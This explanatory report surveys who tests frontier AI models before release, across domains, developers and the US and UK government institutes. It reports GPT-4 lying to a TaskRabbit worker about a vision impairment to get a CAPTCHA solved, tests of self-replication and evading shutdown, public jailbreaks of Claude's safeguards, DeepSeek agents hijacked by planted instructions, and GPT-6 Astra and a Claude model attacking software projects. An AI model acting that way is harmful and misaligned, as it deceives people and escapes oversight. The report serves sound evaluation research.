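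One participant was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4 to look for power-seeking. A capable system might seek resources and try to avoid being shut down, because both would help it pursue almost any goal. ARC examined one specific form of this risk, which was whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

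ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account with a language-model provider, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. ARC broke this into smaller tasks, in which GPT-4 had to run a phishing attack on a particular person, install an open-source language model on a new server, make sensible plans that accounted for its own vulnerabilities, and hide its traces on the server it was using.

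Another task was to hire people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and make up an excuse instead. GPT-4 then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

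*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later review of this famous case, points out that ARC's full report describes a good deal of human help, with a person suggesting and facilitating some of the model's actions. The episode shows that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie when a task called for one, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-4 would have contacted a worker, or needed to lie to one, without a human steering it.

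ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, but it tested only early versions and could not train them further for the task. The released model could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to the earlier versions' limitations. OpenAI said that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own further training for a reliable judgement of the released model. The first row of the table therefore has a named organisation and a published report under autonomy, but no outside result for the model that customers used.

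### Domains that gained outside testers

METR and its predecessor, ARC Evals, tested autonomy in at least five of the ten releases, more than any other evaluator tested in any domain. In 2023 OpenAI called autonomous replication a speculative risk and had more concrete evidence of danger in other areas. Autonomy was most likely tested anyway because ARC already existed, cared about this risk and had a way to test for it. No comparable organisation seems to have been ready to test a language model's knowledge of chemical weapons.

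Outside testing of biological and cyberattack risks moved from individual experts to organisations, with a gap in between. For GPT-4, OpenAI contracted outside security specialists, who found that the model could explain some vulnerabilities when the code was short enough for it to read, but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported no outside test in either domain. OpenAI ran its own set of 172 hacking challenges, and GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. OpenAI also had experts and novices answer questions about biological threats, using either the internet or GPT-4o, and compared how well they did.

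The gap closed in October 2024, when the US and UK government institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. Specialist companies followed, and by August 2025 three outside organisations had tested GPT-5 for biology risks and three for cyberattack risks. Nearly every table cell that names an outside tester in these two domains includes a government institute. Without the institutes, the table would name only SecureBio for biology.

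Outside tests of deception began with GPT-4o and depended heavily on Apollo Research, which appears in four rows. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that for one model, apparently o3, the only tests of deception and scheming came from Apollo. An outside evaluator normally checks a developer's own conclusion, but here the developer had no internal test to check. This made Apollo's work more valuable, but a single scheduling problem could have left deception and scheming untested.

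### Domains that stayed nearly empty

Outsiders tested for nuclear and radiological weapons risks in 2023, but system cards describe almost no such tests after that. OpenAI's outside experts asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. In some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours of research without a loss of accuracy, although it was often vague or wrong when they asked for instructions with many steps. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o, its framework still grouped all four kinds of weapon in one category. OpenAI rated the model low risk in that category but described only biological tests.

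xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is unusually frank on this subject. xAI states that it did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities at all. It argues that governments restrict the relevant information, which makes models less likely to learn it in training, and that the materials are hard to obtain because of monitoring and controls. This is a fair reason to worry less about nuclear weapons than about biological ones. But it is a prediction about what a test would find, and no outsider checked it. The argument is also weaker for crude radiological devices, where OpenAI's experts had found some relevant knowledge in GPT-4 two years earlier.

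The only later entry in the nuclear column is Google's, and it is doubtful. Google told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, but that label could include a tester who asked only about viruses. A combined label can also be used when the testing is mostly about biology rather than chemistry, as it was for GPT-5. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Institute found no evaluation of chemical risk by either Anthropic or an outsider.

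The mismatch between measured risk and outside testing is clearest for manipulation. In 2024 OpenAI's framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI rated GPT-4o low risk in three of them and borderline medium in persuasion, which set the model's overall rating. In OpenAI's own experiments, GPT-4o's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but did better in three of twelve comparisons. In a voice study with more than 3,800 participants, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human ones.

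OpenAI did not assign outside evaluators according to these ratings. Persuasion had the highest risk rating, but METR examined autonomy, one of the low-risk categories, and Apollo Research examined scheming, which was not a category. Some individual red-teamers looked at misinformation and impersonation, and worried that false claims might be more persuasive in an emotional voice. No outside organisation repeated OpenAI's persuasion experiments, although a university group with a budget for survey participants could probably have done so.

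METR's work could still be useful despite the low rating, because it helps to test a capability before it becomes dangerous. But the choice is easier to explain by which evaluators were available than by a ranking of risks. The gap in outside testing of manipulation also continued after GPT-4o, and the table lists no outside tester for it until Microsoft's broad review of GPT-5. xAI tested Grok 4 itself, using a game devised by OpenAI in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. Grok 4 won 12% of the games.

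Developers' safety frameworks can influence even research that has no connection to a developer. Belfer Center researchers used these public frameworks to decide which outside findings might point to a safety hazard. This standard is a sensible way to hold companies to their own promises, but it would make a worrying result hard to classify as a hazard if no framework covered its domain.

Many individual outsiders tested for societal harms such as bias and misinformation, but few outside organisations did. From March to June 2024, more than 100 red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o for bias, privacy problems, illegal content, fraud and much else. OpenAI used their data to build some of its own tests. The red-teamers covered much more than any specialist firm could, but the public has only OpenAI's account of what they found.

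### How the developers differ

OpenAI gives the most information about who tested what, but the timing of some tests limited what they could achieve. METR and Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the version that produces text. METR ran 86 tasks, compared the results with those of people working under various time limits, and found no significant increase in autonomy over GPT-4. If METR had found a dangerous increase, the model would already have been in use. The outside tests of GPT-5 came before its public release, but OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that they finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. This matters most for autonomy and AI research, where METR has argued that internal use is already dangerous.

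Anthropic's early cards name the outside evaluators but give almost no detail about their work. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (June 2024) reports that the UK institute tested a near-final version of the model and shared its results with its US counterpart, but it does not include the results or the domains tested. It also reports that METR made "an initial exploration" of abilities relevant to autonomy, again without results. The model was not a large enough advance to trigger the full set of tests in Anthropic's policy, so the outside testing was voluntary.

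Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded version, published on 22 October 2024, has the same weakness. Anthropic names both institutes and METR twice, in nearly identical sentences, without saying what any of them tested. METR's entry under autonomy in the table is therefore an inference from its speciality. Anthropic also mentions that independent red-teamers, whom it doesn't name, tested the model's new ability to operate a computer against Anthropic's usage policy.

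The model card leaves unclear which domains the US and UK institutes tested, but the institutes themselves named them four weeks later. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported on 19 November that they had run "separate but complementary tests" of biology, cyberattack, software and safety. The US institute, then called US AISI, published a technical report (US AISI, 2024) with separate analyses of cyberattack, of software and AI development, and of safeguards.

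By 2025 Anthropic was giving a reason for at least some outside tests. It hired Apollo Research to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4 for abilities and tendencies related to sabotage. Its stated purpose, quoted in the blog post *notes on claude 4 system card*, was "to help reduce the risk of blind spots in our own assessment". Anthropic also gave third-party assessments their own section in the Claude 4 system card.

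For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Future of Life Institute lists two outside evaluators, the UK institute and Apollo Research, both of which examined misalignment. The UK institute received an early version on 22 September 2025, a week before the public release. It varied important features of its test scenarios to see which affected the model's behaviour. Both evaluators sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that it could try to reproduce them on other versions, including the final one. This is good practice because outsiders rarely have enough time with the finished model, and it partly solves that problem.

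For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google described the domains tested but withheld the testers' names, the opposite of what Anthropic had done in 2024. The testers came from civil society and commercial organisations and covered autonomous systems, cyberattack, CBRN and societal risk. They chose their own methods, and Google paid them for their time. At most, they received API access with safety filters switched off, so none of them could inspect the model's internal workings.

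Google's staff also collected the testers' analyses and raw data, rated the severity of the harms under Google's own framework, and wrote the reports. This meant a tester who thought an answer was dangerous could see Google publish a milder judgement. Readers do not know who the testers were, so they cannot ask whether the testers agreed with Google's judgements, check their expertise, or find out whether they depend on Google for most of their income.

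xAI's card has even less. It refers to "third-party testing" to support the claim that Grok 4 was below the level of a human professional at carrying out a whole cyberattack. xAI does not name the tester or describe the test, and it gives no score. It used public benchmarks for biology, where Grok 4 beat human experts by a wide margin: 60% against 22% on a virology test for the version sold to developers. xAI called biology its area of highest concern, yet the only outside test it mentions is in cybersecurity.

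Meta reported no outside tests of Llama 4. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta described some of its own tests for weapons and cyberattack risks, including some that experts had designed, but gave few details. This gap is especially bad because Llama 4, like gpt-oss, is an open-weight model that its developer cannot recall.

Even in the best rows, most of the evaluations are the developer's own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them and found that 68% were internal. It could identify only a few outside evaluators, and the same ones recurred across developers. A cell that names an outside evaluator may therefore represent one short test alongside several internal ones.

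### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute has tried to fill these gaps by asking companies directly. In a summer 2025 survey, it asked whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test a model before release, and invited them to list each organisation and the domains it tested. Three companies answered. OpenAI gave a full list for o3, which is the basis of the o3 row in the table. xAI answered "No". Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, answered "Yes" but withheld the names.

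Zhipu did not name its evaluators, and its answer is hard to interpret for other reasons too. The question was about completed tests, but the company wrote that "we intend to share our model" with certain independent organisations. According to the Future of Life Institute, Zhipu also selected four different publication arrangements, including one that let evaluators publish without approval and another in which the company would publish the report itself, possibly with redactions. The terms may have differed between evaluators, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing who the evaluators were.

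The Institute's Winter 2025 edition covered newer models and more companies. It combined their answers with information from system cards:

| Developer and model | Names of outside testers | Domains | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Given | Given for each tester | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Given | Misalignment | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Withheld | Four broad areas | 3 to 5 weeks |
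| xAI, Grok 4 | Withheld | Not given | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | One given | "General safety issues" | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | No mention of outside tests | None | None |

Z.ai now named a tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a government ministry. The phrase "general safety issues" is too vague to show which risks were tested. In another answer, Z.ai mentioned outside evaluations of scheming, cyberattack and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) but did not say who did them.

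xAI changed its answer from "No" to "Yes". Both answers may be true, since the first may have concerned an earlier model. By its own account xAI gave an outside tester more time than any other developer in the table, and access to a version without safety training. These are excellent conditions for a capability test. But xAI did not tell the Institute who the testers were or which domains they examined, so the public can learn nothing from the results beyond the single sentence on cyberattack in its card.

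Some evaluators may prefer to stay anonymous, for instance because they work on weapons and fear becoming targets. A company could still publish the domain, method and result of their tests. Google's answer leaves out the evaluators' names but gives the domains, which makes it more useful than xAI's.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June, suggests that the gap between developers has persisted. OpenAI now ranks first for risk assessment, which the Institute attributes to a broader set of evaluations and "diverse engagement with external testing". Its lead is small, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also received a C+. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and the French company Mistral failed.

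Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Institute's survey this time. xAI, which had answered both rounds in 2025, did not. The Institute also criticised xAI for having no data on AI research and development, a domain where data was already missing for Grok 4.

These grades measure effort more than coverage. The risk-assessment grade combines six indicators, three of which concern outsiders: independent review of the developer's evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). A developer can score well on all three even if only its own staff test an entire risk domain. OpenAI ranked first although GPT-5.5 had no outside test of self-improvement.

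Evaluators' own publications can sometimes correct a system card's account of who tested what. METR's list of its model reports, which appears alongside *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, marks those it produced in partnership with the developer. One of these, dated 22 September 2026, covers Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For autonomy, readers can therefore compare a developer's card with the evaluator's list. They cannot do the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4, because Google and xAI did not name their testers.

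## Government institutes and national-security priorities

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research choose their own specialities, but ministers and officials set the priorities of the government institutes in Britain and the United States. A political decision can therefore add or remove an outside test at several developers at once. Since early 2025 both governments have steered their institutes towards national security, and the effects on which risks get a public test have been uneven.

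### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes, which then shared the name AI Safety Institute, jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, in late 2024. Each institute ran its own tests for a limited period before each model's release and gave the developer its first findings before then.

The Claude test covered biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and safeguards, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists the same domains except safeguards. The institutes had an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, which may be why they did not test its safeguards.

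In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The institutes' software sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of its previous steps. The model replied with a command, which the software ran on an isolated virtual computer, and the next message included the result. This cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. In the US hacking test of o1, for example, the model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and one success counted as a solution. Staff first tried the setup on practice tasks and fixed any prompts or tools that were limiting the model's performance.

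The table gives each model's score, with the best score among the comparison models in brackets.

| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
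| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The apprentice-level score for o1 comes from the US and UK AI Safety Institutes' technical report, *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024). NIST's summary gives 36% instead, and neither document explains the difference.

These scores are less stable than they look. The o1 test compared o1 with four models, including the upgraded Claude, that had all been in the Claude test. Between the two tests, the best score among those four rose from 36% to 46% on the apprentice-level challenges and fell from 57% to 49% on improving a machine-learning model. The models had not changed, so the difference must come from the set-up, the scoring or chance. A ten-point gap between two models in one of these tests may therefore mean very little.

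In biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude scored well below human experts on every type of question except those about tables in research papers. With access to bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute also tested biology but withheld its findings for both models. The institutes' only published biology results therefore come from a test that any university could have run once the models were on sale.

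The US and UK institutes both got past Claude's safeguards. The US institute needed only jailbreaks that were already public, and the UK institute added some of its own.

In their report on Claude, also titled *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), the institutes warn that they covered "a narrow set of domains" and that the results do not show whether the model is safe to release. They expected real users, with more time, to find better techniques. They also spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, so the scores may understate what the models could do. The version of o1 they received often made mistakes when calling tools, which they could only partly work around.

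As part of the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, and from the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA read records of the model's attempts. They judged how realistic the challenges were and how the model might do in real attacks. This review would have been hard for a private evaluator to arrange.

The published tests already covered less than the UK institute's stated interests. In 2024 the AI Security Institute listed societal impacts among its priorities, including whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs, but neither joint report has a chapter on that subject.

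### Britain drops bias from the remit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute in 2023, promised it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

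In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which Kyle's department would handle through other programmes. Kyle also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

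People disagreed about how much this changed. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told the press that the focus had been on security from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported. The joint tests of 2024 mostly support Hogarth's account. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and society, was still "deeply concerned" because the government had now explicitly excluded bias.

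The UK AI Security Institute's later work fits Kyle's letter on bias but is much broader than the new name suggests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems and covers six areas, none of them bias: cyberattack, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and societal impacts. The institute has measured whether models can copy themselves to other computers, and success on those tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It has also studied persuasion, emotional dependence and the growing use of AI agents for risky tasks such as transferring assets, all of which affect how well a society copes with AI.

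The institute also took up alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Seven months after its change of name, it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment. In September 2026 it measured how often GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Two months earlier, a Claude model had attacked a real project during one of the institute's tests.

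Kyle allowed for this in his letter, where he warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. Persuasion stayed in the remit on different grounds. The institute now groups it with cyberattack and with chemistry and biology as domains "critical to security and innovation". A subject can evidently stay in the remit if somebody can describe it as a security risk, which is easy enough for persuasion but much harder for, say, a model that marks down job applicants with foreign names.

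The institute's societal work is less useful than its cyberattack work for judging a particular model. The institute publishes cyberattack results for named models, but it wrote the trends report to show general progress, not to compare specific models or developers. The report shows that models are becoming more persuasive, but not whether the institute tested GPT-5 for persuasion or what it found.

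### "Demonstrable risks" in the United States

In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its evaluations would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also investigate "malign foreign influence" from US adversaries' AI systems. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) called the new name a sign that the government now put innovation, speed and global competitiveness ahead of long-term risk and public accountability.

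The word "demonstrable" favours risks that somebody already knows how to test. Anyone can demonstrate that a model can hack by having it solve a hacking challenge. It is harder to demonstrate that a model can speed up AI research or deceive its overseers, and much of the evidence is inside the companies. If a government tester waits for a demonstration before investigating a risk, the developer will usually have to provide one.

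AI development is the clearest case. In 2024 the US institute measured how well Claude and o1 could improve machine-learning models. Lutnick did not mention this work, but he was only giving examples, so CAISI could have continued it. Yet OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 mention CAISI only in connection with biology, chemistry, cyberattack and safeguards. CAISI had experience with AI development tests and could have run them on GPT-5.5 in METR's absence.

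CAISI did continue to test safeguards. Anthropic reported that both institutes had attacked several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, before it released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI has also signed agreements to test the three companies' models before and after release. This could be a large improvement for xAI, which named no outside tester for Grok 4, though mainly in the domains that CAISI favours.

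The US institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The institute's remit still lists the same three demonstrable risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

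### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's remit also includes testing that no developer would commission. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI did not need the company's permission, and the government alone chose what to test.

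CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.
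- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
- The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

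CAISI measured the last of these with a set of politically sensitive questions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In a later NIST evaluation, CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, a "CCP alignment score".

Some of this work is valuable. The hijacking result matters to any company thinking of letting a DeepSeek agent read its email, and the Future of Life Institute had found no outside tests reported in DeepSeek's own publications. Testing for political narratives is also reasonable, since a model with millions of users could spread a government's falsehoods widely. But CAISI tested only for Chinese propaganda. American models repeated it less often than DeepSeek's, but the results don't show whether either group repeats falsehoods that suit the US government.

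The evaluation also had a competitive purpose. It covered cost and market adoption, which are not safety risks, though CAISI's remit explicitly includes adoption. The institutes had tested software engineering in 2024 partly because AI might help build more capable AI. This evaluation used it to show which country was ahead, and Lutnick announced the results by saying "American AI dominates". None of this makes the measurements wrong, but they would be more credible if someone without a stake in the contest repeated them.

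NIST's list of key findings omits biological and chemical weapons, although Lutnick had named both among CAISI's main concerns. The omission is strange for an evaluation of open-weight models. CAISI may have tested for these weapons and kept the results secret, as the UK institute did with biology in 2024, but readers cannot tell. NIST's list of CAISI publications shows later evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and two Z.ai models, so Chinese developers that rarely commission outside tests are now tested regularly.

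### Classified nuclear testing

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to have a government tester. To grade a model's answers, a tester must know which ones are right. Biology specialists can usually rely on published science, but US law keeps much of the design of a working nuclear weapon secret, so a private evaluator could not reliably tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. An evaluator who did know the answers could reveal secrets just by publishing which questions the model got right.

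The US Department of Energy's laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons, so their staff can write questions from classified knowledge, run them on closed systems and mark the answers. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, and it lists the department among the agencies it develops tests with.

Anthropic reported in the Claude 4 system card that it left nuclear and radiological testing of its models to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile. The company said it did not publish the results.

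This secrecy makes it hard to count outside tests from public documents. When a system card gives no nuclear results, a government may have tested the model thoroughly without the results being published, or there may have been no test, as xAI admitted for Grok 4. A developer could remove most of this uncertainty, without helping anyone build a bomb, by stating which agency tested which version and whether the agency asked for changes.

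### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the US government a new role in testing AI models. It instructs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has passed a secret threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model".

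Under a voluntary framework, developers can then ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, which can use the early access to strengthen their defences.

The order's testing provisions address only cyberattack and do not mention biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons, autonomy or manipulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary issued the same day, refers more generally to "new cyber and national security considerations" but adds no other domain. The provisions would therefore not cover a model that had alarming knowledge of biological viruses but was poor at hacking.

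The hacking threshold may matter less for general-purpose models, since a model that is exceptional at hacking is usually strong in science too. Once officials have access, the order does not restrict what they may test. The threshold matters more for specialised biology models, which may never come near it. It also matters for general models with strong cyber safeguards if the agencies test them with those safeguards in place, a choice the order leaves to them.

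Little is known about what the government has tested. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says CAISSI has a role in the framework. It also relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. If CAISSI tested GPT-6 Astra under the framework, this secrecy could explain why the system card has no capability results from CAISSI.

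The order also disclaims any power to require a licence, but the government has pressed developers in other ways. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice. If that is right, a developer has good reason to care about the cyber threshold and spend its testing budget there, even though participation is voluntary.

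The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, which have security clearances and do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Both suggestions are sensible, and the first would give a secret test something like a methodology review, but neither would add a risk domain.

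### The UK institute's test of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute's latest cyber test shows how much effort a favoured domain can receive. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that institute staff used a new cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated computer network in which people or models can practise attacks safely.

Most hacking challenges, such as the 47 the institute used in 2024, contain a flaw planted for the solver to find. The builders of Zero Energy planted no route into the network, so the model had to find a way in by itself. They designed the network like a well-run company's system, worked out how attackers might threaten it and had the security design reviewed.

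GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the UK's hardest cyber test (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute had expected the cyber range to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The institute reported in its blog post on the test that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Both successful models carried out original security research during the test.

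When nobody has planted a way into a network, a model's failure to break in might mean that the model is weak or that the network is secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been hard to interpret if it had been the only model tested. After newer models broke in, the institute knew that a route existed and that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed it.

The test conditions also made the attack easier. No defenders were watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A real attacker would have to obtain that access first, and a competent security team might notice the intrusion within five hours. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards used in the public versions. Even with these caveats, success in every run is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must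 reassess their resilience now.

The result also gave outside support to OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which the company had based on its own experiments. It became public only in December, when both models were already on sale.

No outsider has published anything comparable on how persuasive GPT-6 Astra is. Both governments prioritize biology, but the public has seen little of what the UK institute knows about it. Government attention therefore leads to deeper testing, but whether the public sees the results depends on how dangerous they are to publish.

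### Whether the focus is justified

The argument that government institutes should test certain risks because they have access to secret knowledge is convincing for nuclear weapons and fairly good for cyberattack, where intelligence agencies know which methods hostile states use. It is weaker for tests that use ordinary hacking challenges or public biology questions, which private evaluators can also run. The UK institute says it prefers to test risks that nobody else covers, but both institutes tested GPT-5 for biology and cyberattack risks, as did private specialists.

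Some repetition is useful, as the Astra result shows, and a risk's severity is a good reason for it. A successful biological attack could kill thousands of people before anyone could withdraw the model. Bias also causes harm, but researchers can usually look for it after release, and the developer can then correct it. Early access, which the institutes have and most academics lack, is therefore more useful for testing weapons risks than for testing bias.

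A narrow mandate is also easier to defend politically. Almost everyone accepts that a government should protect people from attack, but many would object to officials grading a chatbot's opinions. The DeepSeek evaluation lends some support to that worry, because a cabinet secretary used the findings to advertise American products. This makes Kyle's decision to keep the UK institute away from freedom of speech look wiser than many critics thought at the time.

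Kyle's decision on bias is harder to defend. The government's alternative, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports ways of reducing discrimination but does not test unreleased models. Birtwistle warned that a whole range of harms could go unaddressed, and it is unclear which public body would examine a new model for them. Developers can arrange such tests themselves, as OpenAI did in part by asking Microsoft to review GPT-5, but then the company chooses which domains are tested.

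Government testers can also have conflicting interests. CAISI's remit includes protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which could conflict with publishing unfavourable findings about their products. A government that wants to buy a model also has some reason to hope it passes. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, saw the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI.

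The easiest improvement would be for the UK institute to publish persuasion results for named models. It already has the staff, runs the experiments and treats persuasion as a security issue, so its mandate would not need to change. Some developers might dislike the comparison, though, and give the institute less early access.

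## Risk categories dropped from or moved within safety frameworks

Persuasion is the best-known example of a risk that a developer stopped tracking. OpenAI began tracking it in December 2023 and dropped it in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework. This case offers little evidence that dropped risks also lose their outside testers, mainly because no outside organisation seems to have been testing persuasion before the change.

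### OpenAI's list before and after the revision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It also included an entry for "unknown unknowns", meaning severe risks not yet identified. OpenAI called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for additions.

In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still listed all of these and announced a revised framework for later that year, with refinements to its thresholds, mitigation strategies "and more". The revision, published on 15 April, split two of the old categories and moved several risks into the new research categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds.

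| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Research category |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, within model autonomy | Tracked |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research category |
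| Long-range autonomy (long tasks without human direction) | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research category |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed |
| Deception | Tracked, within persuasion | Within a research category, undermining safeguards |
| Sandbagging | Not listed | Research category |
| Unknown unknowns | Separate entry | Removed |

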